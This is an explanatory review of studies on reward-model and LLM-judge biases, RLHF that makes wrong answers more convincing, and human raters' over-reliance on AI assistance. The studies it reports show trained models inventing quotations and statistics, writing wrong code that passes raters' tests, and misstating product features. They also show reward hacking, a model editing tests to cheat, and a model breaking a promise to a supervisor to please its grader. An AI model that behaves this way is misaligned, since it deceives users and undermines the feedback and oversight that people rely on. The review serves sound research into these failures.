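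To control what a reward model learned, Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had labeled. They deleted every pair in which either answer used a format they were studying, which left 71,600 pairs. Then they added a few pairs in which one answer had a list or bold type and the other didn't, and always marked the formatted answer as preferred. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on separate pairs.

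| Pairs added | Bold scored higher | List scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About a hundred added pairs were enough to raise the win rate of lists from 50% to 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues had deleted all other formatted pairs, so these pairs, though less than 1% of the data, were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and the list never lost in them. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of pairs in which the list lost would push the score the other way. The experiment shows how easily a small, one-sided batch can decide the score of a rare feature, such as an emoji, but not that 1% of the labels can outweigh the other 99%.

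The first row of the table shows more directly what the reward model itself adds. With no formatted pairs in its training data, it still scored the response with bold type higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias, though the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 64%. If the bias is real, it may come from Llama 3 8B, the language model they built the reward model on. Llama 3 8B used bold type in more than half of its AlpacaEval answers. Training on this reward model's choices made formatting even more common, so deleting the formatted pairs wasn't enough to fix the problem.

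### Five features in controlled pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and reward model preferences on the same counterfactual pairs, which none of the audits above did. It covered five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites form the pair, and the original answer is discarded. Any rewrite by a language model also introduces small, unrequested changes, and this procedure puts such changes into both versions. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain version might mention "healthy blood pressure", while the version with jargon has "hemodynamic homeostasis".

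For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The raters were crowd workers in the United States and Britain for every feature except vagueness. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, and three of the researchers rated those pairs. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. All four were trained on the Skywork collection, a mixture of public preference datasets.

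The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while human majorities chose it in 33.7%. The figures for jargon were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also favored the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the researchers did, but they chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. They picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about equally often. This is a much stronger preference than Soumik's two readers showed for markdown.

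Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the average correlation between the amount of a feature and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

The reward models preferred longer answers, and they can't have learned this by accurately copying a slight human preference. If people had slightly preferred longer answers, the majority would have chosen them a little more than half the time, but it chose them a third of the time.

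The training data may explain why the reward models favor structure and jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. The labels therefore slightly favored jargon, even though people disliked it when shown it by itself. Both can be true if jargon usually comes with expertise. Raters would then choose the answer that shows more expertise, and the reward model would mistakenly give some of the credit to the vocabulary, even though the raters may never have preferred jargon.

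Another possibility is that the labels came from judges with different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human, but the Skywork collection includes datasets labeled by models.

Whatever its origin, the conflict matters because a language model can exploit it during training. Technical vocabulary is easier to acquire than real expertise, so if the reward model rewards both, the easiest way to raise the score is to add vocabulary alone, as the rewrites did. A preference that raters hold weakly, or only seem to hold, can therefore become a strong incentive. The problem would be hard to detect from the labels, because expertise and technical vocabulary mostly occur together in ordinary answers.

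The 39.4% figure should be discounted somewhat. Its largest components are jargon and vagueness, both above 50%, and the researchers who rated vagueness began with the view that preferring a vague answer to a scientific question is a clear flaw. Raters often disagreed about length. The published agreement rates imply that all three gave the same verdict on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that produced a majority, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness. If every rater had a 39% chance of choosing the longer version of any pair, panels of three would choose it 34% of the time, as these did, but two such panels would disagree on 45% of pairs. Much of a reward model's disagreement with one panel could therefore come from noise in the panel's ratings. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is harder to dismiss, because this kind of noise pulls a rate toward 50% but not past it.

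The rewrites also don't perfectly isolate the feature being tested. In the published example for length, the longer version specifies 30 minutes of daily exercise and mentions cortisol, so it adds information and jargon as well as words. People may have disliked the prose rather than its length. The appendix also repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the "plain" versions may still have been structured.

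### Retraining on counterexamples

To correct a reward model's bias toward a feature such as jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained it on pairs in which the answer with that feature loses. They started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The original chosen answer remained the winner. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs so that the model wouldn't learn that these features always lose.

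| Feature | Change in how often it scored higher (points) | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% interval for the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. A single model trained against length, jargon and vagueness together chose the version with jargon in about 23% of pairs, close to the human rate of 20.9%. It chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, still well above the human rate of 33.7%.

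The method clearly changes what a reward model favors, but it brought the reward models measurably closer to people on only two features, and for one of these the researchers themselves supplied the human judgments. Disagreement with people may even have increased for structure and sycophancy. The reward models had matched people on structure and favored flattery less than people did, so training them to favor both features less moved them away from the human majority. A developer might want that anyway for flattery. The new pairs treat a feature as bad, so someone first has to decide whether it is. No new pair differs only in that feature, because the answer given the added jargon, for example, had already lost for other reasons.

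### Memorized authors and raters

Reward models can also learn features of a dataset that are unrelated to what makes an answer good. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained the same small reward model 25 times, leaving out a different group of raters each time, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and missing from 5. They measure memorization as the probability the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice when it has trained on the pair, minus the probability when it hasn't. If these are 0.9 and 0.4, the model has memorized the label, but if both are 0.9, it has learned a rule that covers the case.

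Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets in which people judged answers to their own prompts. In PRISM, about 1,400 people compared answers from 21 language models. The other was the English part of Community Alignment, the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In that dataset, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. The researchers then tested which of 84 automatically labeled features, along with facts about the raters and models, predicted memorization.

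The strength of the rater's preference best predicted whether the reward model memorized a pair. It memorized clear-cut pairs rather than close ones, because widening the gap between scores that are already in the right order is an easy way to reduce the training penalty. In PRISM, the next best predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward model wasn't given the names, but it could detect differences in style. It gave high scores to answers from certain models, mostly the ones that people also liked. When a rater rejected such an answer, the reward model tended to predict the choice correctly only if it had been trained on that label.

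A reward model that relies on recognizing good authors will look accurate on test pairs from the same 21 models, but its score may be much less informative for a new model that has picked up a favored author's mannerisms. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on authors and rater groups absent from training.

In Community Alignment, where style can't reveal the author, the reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and treat the recruitment wave as an artifact that the reward model memorized. But these people may want different things from an answer, and the reward model may have learned mostly from everyone else. It would then serve them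 worst, and calling their choices an artifact would hide the problem.

Length followed another pattern, which Verhoeven and colleagues call overgeneralization. On unseen pairs, the reward model tended to favor the longer and more complex answer. It had memorized individual exceptions in the training data, including one-word answers that raters chose, but kept the general preference. This alone doesn't prove that the model exaggerated the raters' preference, because a model that faithfully copied their 56% lean toward longer answers would also be wrong whenever a rater chose the shorter one. It does mean that accuracy on the training data overstates how well the model predicts raters' choices on new pairs. The answers a language model writes during RLHF are all new, so the memorized exceptions don't offset the reward model's preference for length.

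These are associations, not causal effects, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The main reward model had only a billion parameters, though a smaller trial with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### When a machine supplies the labels

An audit that starts with a list of suspected biases can find only those. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts instead from cases in which people and an LLM judge disagreed, and extracts the features that distinguish the answers the judge wrongly favored. To measure each bias's strength, the researchers take cases in which the judge and the people agreed, rewrite an answer to change the feature, and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

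According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the November 2026 preprint drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the verdict in 28.6% of cases on average, and in 39.4% for GPT-4o. The average was 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. In separate tests, changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time. Subtracting the estimated effect of each bias, without retraining the judge, corrected about 31.8% of the shifts.

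A reversal can be correct, because people judged only the original answers and might have judged the rewritten ones differently. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. Some rewrites would also reverse verdicts whatever feature they targeted, simply because the text is different, and the two-step rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is meant to remove that effect. The way the researchers found the features is stronger evidence, because they drew them from cases in which people had unanimously rejected the judge's choice.

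More capable judges are still biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a second-generation Skywork reward model were both highly susceptible to several of them.

When an LLM judge's verdicts replace human labels, a reward model trained on them will exaggerate people's slight preferences. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by other models. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, and their tastes varied widely. A panel of LLM judges preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. The judges could be nearly unanimous without judging badly, because if readers are split 55 to 45 on every pair, always naming the more popular story is the best way to predict a single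 reader's choice. But a verdict records only the winner, so a reward model fitted to the judges' verdicts would put the reasoning model's stories about 4 points ahead, compared with about 0.2 points if it were fitted to the human choices.

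## Tests of whether trained models become more convincing when wrong

If a biased reward model trains a language model to pad its answers, raters may notice the padding and mark the answers down rather than be misled. However, Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) compared a model's answers before and after RLHF, on questions with known correct answers, and found that raters accepted more wrong answers after training. Other researchers later checked the code and found that, on the reading task, the training had withheld most of the information the model needed to answer correctly.

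### The experiment

On the reading task, the model receives a passage, a question and two possible answers, one correct and the other the most popular wrong answer. It has to pick one and argue for it. On the programming task, it writes a Python program to solve a given problem. Wen and colleagues started with two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first taught the models to imitate good answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning on an automatic reward.

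The reading experiments used two rewards, one from a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages, and the other from a general reward model trained on 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The programming experiments had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two easy tests.

The raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computer science and electronic engineering students. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the first group and 20 for the second, but after a practice round they dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, checked carelessly or submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct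 verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that each output was correct in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

For each dataset, raters judged both versions of the model on 250 questions. Correctness hardly changed with training, but approval rose under all three rewards:

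| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that neither version had an advantage from questions where errors are harder to spot.

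The first two rows of the table show that raters approved more wrong outputs but few or no additional correct ones, so they hadn't simply become more lenient. Let w be the extra approvals of wrong outputs and c the extra approvals of correct ones, both as a percentage of all outputs. If correctness stays the same, approval changes by w + c, and the share of wrong verdicts changes by w − c. For programming, these changes are 14.3 and 14.4, so w is about 14 and c is about zero, meaning that practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward on reading, w is 8.4 and c is 1.0. With the task-specific reward, w is 10.8 and c is −4.8, so raters also approved fewer correct answers. Their verdicts were then wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

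The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each false positive rate rests on only about 100 questions. If one rater judged each output, each increase has a margin of error of around 13 points. Most raters made more errors when judging the trained models, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. The share who did was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, where the evidence is weakest because there were only ten raters (p = 0.049). Raters didn't try less hard with the trained models either. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on a trained model's program and 540 on a starting model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained one.

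To check that the flawed rewards were responsible for the rise in false positives, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, raters often answered that they were unsure, because the model had not been rewarded for writing a convincing argument.

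### How the wrong answers convinced people

Wen and colleagues used the raters' written explanations of their verdicts to work out what had changed. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more persuasive. On a question about open-access journals, the starting model argued in generalities, while the trained model produced a supposed quotation with estimates of the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. A rater agreed with the trained model because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

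The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. Its arguments were more consistent too. The starting model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which raters noticed easily. The trained model kept to one answer and made subtler errors about causes. This consistency helped mislead raters, though it would be a strength in an argument for a correct answer.

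On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that the reward favored programs that pass the kind of easy tests raters write.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. Raters found the fault in the starting model's program by reading it. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests, saw it pass them all and approved it. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading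 past the end of a list.

"Mislead" here describes the effect on raters; the study does not show that the model intended it. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

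### What the code revealed

Wen and colleagues' main claim is that this behavior emerges from standard training, without anyone trying to cause it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique in the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training was far from standard. They had planned to build on the study, and began to look for faults when their copies of the trained model gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which they hadn't known.

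The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens, so its limit explains only part of the cut. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question. It classified them as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o is reasonably reliable here, since it answered 95% and 92% of these questions correctly when given the full passage.

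A model that could work out 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5). The starting model was already right about 52% of the time, so it could gain only about 4 percentage points by reading more carefully.

The reward models couldn't reward correctness either, because they never saw the passage. During reinforcement learning, their input was only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The task-specific reward model had also learned from human verdicts without the passage, so it could learn which arguments sounded right but couldn't check a quotation. With such a reward, inventing convincing evidence for an arbitrary answer is close to the best strategy.

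Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though the language model saw the beginning of the passage. So readers couldn't have discovered the problem from the table.

The control trained on true correctness is some evidence against the strongest version of the critique. If that training used the same shortened passages, the model still learned to answer correctly more often, perhaps by using clues in the wording of the options. But that reward came from the answer key, so it could teach the model to use such clues, which a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones couldn't do.

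The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result. The result is also limited as evidence about RLHF because Wen and colleagues wrote the reward by hand to imitate raters' habits, rather than training a reward model on human labels.

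### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the training score rises while accuracy falls slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and rewrote the prompts so that the language model reasoned before choosing an answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training score rose too. In an appendix, they report a rise in accuracy from 36% to 70% during training and mention that some early answers hit the length limit before naming a choice, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

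The original pattern is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. To test whether the missing passages had caused it, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the passages mattered, but the reward hacking did not return.

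This undermines their statement that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. Changing the model and prompts together was enough to remove the hacking, and they didn't test the two changes separately. They also define reward hacking in this test as a rising score with falling accuracy. A rising score with flat accuracy wouldn't count, even though Wen and colleagues reported something close to that, with approval rising and correctness almost unchanged.

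In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as part of the design. They argue that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They add that common training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may have the same problem. They call their trained model a "model organism", meaning a model built to study a particular failure, but maintain that the deception was unintended.

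The defense is more convincing for the reward model than for the language model. People do judge work they can't fully check, as in the logs where a missing line could hide an error. However, the raters in this experiment had the whole passage and three minutes, while the reward model had no passage. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier research the design followed, judges who couldn't see the passage had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Hiding the passage from the language model only makes honest answers harder to produce, and doesn't imitate any limitation of raters.

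### What survives

The rerun covered one of the three settings because each run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days, and Chandna and colleagues had a tight academic budget. They didn't repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was trained this way, but Chandna and colleagues consider user feedback importantly different from the judgments of paid raters.

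Without a new human study, nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors are more convincing than before. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, so it can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Raters would be more likely to approve any given wrong answer, but wrongly approved answers would fall from about 24% of all answers before training (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% after it (0.28 × 0.702).

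The faults in the code don't affect the raters' verdicts. Experienced people with a financial reason to be right accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained, and on the reading task they had the full passage. This shows that training on a reward that can't detect errors can make a model's errors harder for people to detect, even if nobody asks for that. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF does the same, because an ordinary developer would try to give the model and the reward model enough information to recognize a correct answer.

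### Customers who found out later

A shopping experiment avoids one of the faults, because the model had the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers on products such as televisions. Customers had to ask about prices and features, which the chatbot could see in a table with a few entries left unspecified. In training, a language model played the customer, chose something to buy and gave feedback before finding out whether the product was suitable. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. In one example, the trained chatbot said two products had the required 8K resolution, although neither did.

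Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use either this chatbot or one trained on feedback the simulated customers gave after learning the outcome. Each person had a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | Average value of the decision | Regret rate |
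|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. People who used the first chatbot would therefore have done better, on average, buying nothing. Yet both groups gave about the same first ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no important difference between the chatbots.

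This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with a chatbot that misinforms them, but weaker evidence that training made the chatbot more convincing, because no participants used the untrained version. The training feedback also came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how training on people's own first ratings would have changed the chatbot.

### Models that serve their grader

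In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues examine how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They call this dependence reward-seeking. In one of their selected examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

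A model may treat a prompt like that as a test and behave differently because of it. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style, such as single quotation marks, while users prefer the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

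gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of single quotes when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may generalize it to users. In early trials with one party at a time, models generalized this way, and the measure failed.

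Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps among those three changed much less. On some individual evaluations, the growth was small or uncertain.

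They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents described the reverse, with the grader rewarding honesty and leadership wanting the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it more honest, while believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed its behavior.

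The method also gave sensible results on models whose training history was known. Redwood Research had trained one model in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests by editing them. Its average gap in the grader's favor, measured on one coding habit, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

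Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader pursues what looks correct over what is correct. If that grader were a hurried rater, or a reward model that imitates one, the model would have an incentive to produce whatever looks right to that rater. But the graders in their documents are automated programs that score code, and the researchers report no test with human raters. Their results show that a model increasingly adapts to its grader during training, but they don't show whether people find its wrong answers more convincing.

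## Experiments in which raters see a model's label, reasoning or verdict

A model's help could let raters check answers they can't check alone, but it may also pull them toward the model's mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code to help raters notice more bugs. It did better than individual people, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with CriticGPT still didn't outperform CriticGPT alone. In trials, debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge, has helped when the models knew something the judge didn't, and has made little difference otherwise.

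Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to know which kinds of help would let people and an AI do better together than either did alone. They chose fact-checking because models already in use often state falsehoods and human raters already find the task hard. Raters checked single sentences instead of whole answers because good gold labels were easier to collect for sentences.

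### Ten ways of checking a fact

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold label.

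The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied about each claim and labeled the sentence. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common label. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this label.

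The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Individual workers from the crowdwork site Prolific, who could search the web but had no AI assistance, were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among them were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority votes. A developer would most want a human opinion on these sentences, where the AI's advice is least reliable.

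Jain and colleagues then ran ten conditions, with a separate group of about 72 raters in each. One group worked alone. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, from its search results to the full fact-check with reasoning, labels and confidence. The tenth group saw two fact-checks supporting opposite labels. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences in three of the conditions.

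| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's label right | AI's label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the others in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Labels with reasoning made raters about 15 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly canceled out, and the overall gain of 2.5 points was not statistically significant.

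Adding the AI's confidence to this output produced the same pattern. A label with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The decline was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when raters saw a label alone or reasoning without a label. Over-reliance was therefore clearest when a label came with reasoning, a confidence score or both.

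Quotes and search results were the only help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without measurably reducing it when the AI was wrong. One possible reason is that raters still had to draw their own conclusions. Another, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge, is that an AI can find good evidence and misread it. Raters may therefore have seen quotes that pointed to the right answer even when the AI was wrong.

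Search results without selected quotes made no significant difference to accuracy, and raters spent the most time per sentence with them. The opposing fact-checks produced the lowest accuracy of any condition, 64.9%, though this wasn't significantly different from no assistance. They contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so raters may have ignored them. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

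The evidence that labels with reasoning cause over-reliance (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that quotes help overall (p = 0.023). Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.023 or lower.

Warnings didn't prevent the over-reliance. The tutorial told raters that the assistant made mistakes, the box with its output said the contents could be misleading, and a note beside each label said the label could be incorrect. In a follow-up, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but raters who saw labels and reasoning still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

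In this set-up, raters saw the run that a reward model scored highest among those that gave the AI's chosen label. The reward model was trained on the preferences of the people who wrote the training fact-checks. When the label was wrong, raters therefore read the highest-scoring argument for the wrong answer. A randomly chosen run might have misled fewer raters, but Jain and colleagues didn't test this.

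### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues also divided the work by the AI's confidence, keeping its label when confidence was above 62% and using the human majority vote otherwise. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was small because the human vote replaced the AI's label on only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%. Accuracy on those sentences rose from 60.5% to 71.3%.

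Adding quotes seemed to more than double the gain. A later group of raters who saw quotes and search results reached 84.5% by majority vote on the 280 sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But the comparison figure, 89.3% without assistance, came from the first experiment, and anyone who had taken part before could join the later one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could explain some of the difference.

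Their third round of experiments suggests that practice explains most of the earlier 2-point gain seen with quotes. By then, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Dividing the work gave 90.3% accuracy when these raters had no assistance and 90.5% when they saw quotes, so the quotes added 0.2 points when raters were equally practiced.

On the 280 difficult sentences, individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with labels and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The AI had not changed and was now about 14 points less accurate than the unassisted raters, so following its labels tended to make them less accurate. The raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, although some of the improvement could have come from less accurate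 people leaving the pool.

These results mean that no single rule determines whether a label helps. For the newer raters in the table, the gain when the AI was right would offset the loss when it was wrong if the AI were right about 53% of the time. For the practiced raters, a label with reasoning and confidence did harm even though the AI was right 60.5% of the time, so their break-even point must be higher. A developer that tested an assistant on new raters and kept using it as they gained practice could get worse labels from them than if it had removed the assistant.

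Dividing the work also requires an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy. The AI rater's confidence did so fairly well, but Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they report the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller on new sentences. In preference rating, a developer might treat a large gap between two reward scores as confidence and send people only the pairs with close scores. People would then never check the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly by a wide margin. In most such pairs from Singhal and colleagues' reward models, the longer answer had the higher score.

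### Suggested labels for conversations

Many judgments of AI answers have no gold label, and in those cases a model's suggestion can change what counts as correct. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, in which 410 crowd workers labeled excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and community support during COVID-19. Workers chose among 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism".

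Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text, as a line of text that also said they came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose.

| Agreement required | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
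|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 people | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 people | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. People agreed unanimously most often when the labels were highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them. Another group saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, and 65% of its labels matched the majority's choice.

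GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, perhaps because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. In the New York experiment, the assisted groups reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on hidden check questions with obvious answers.

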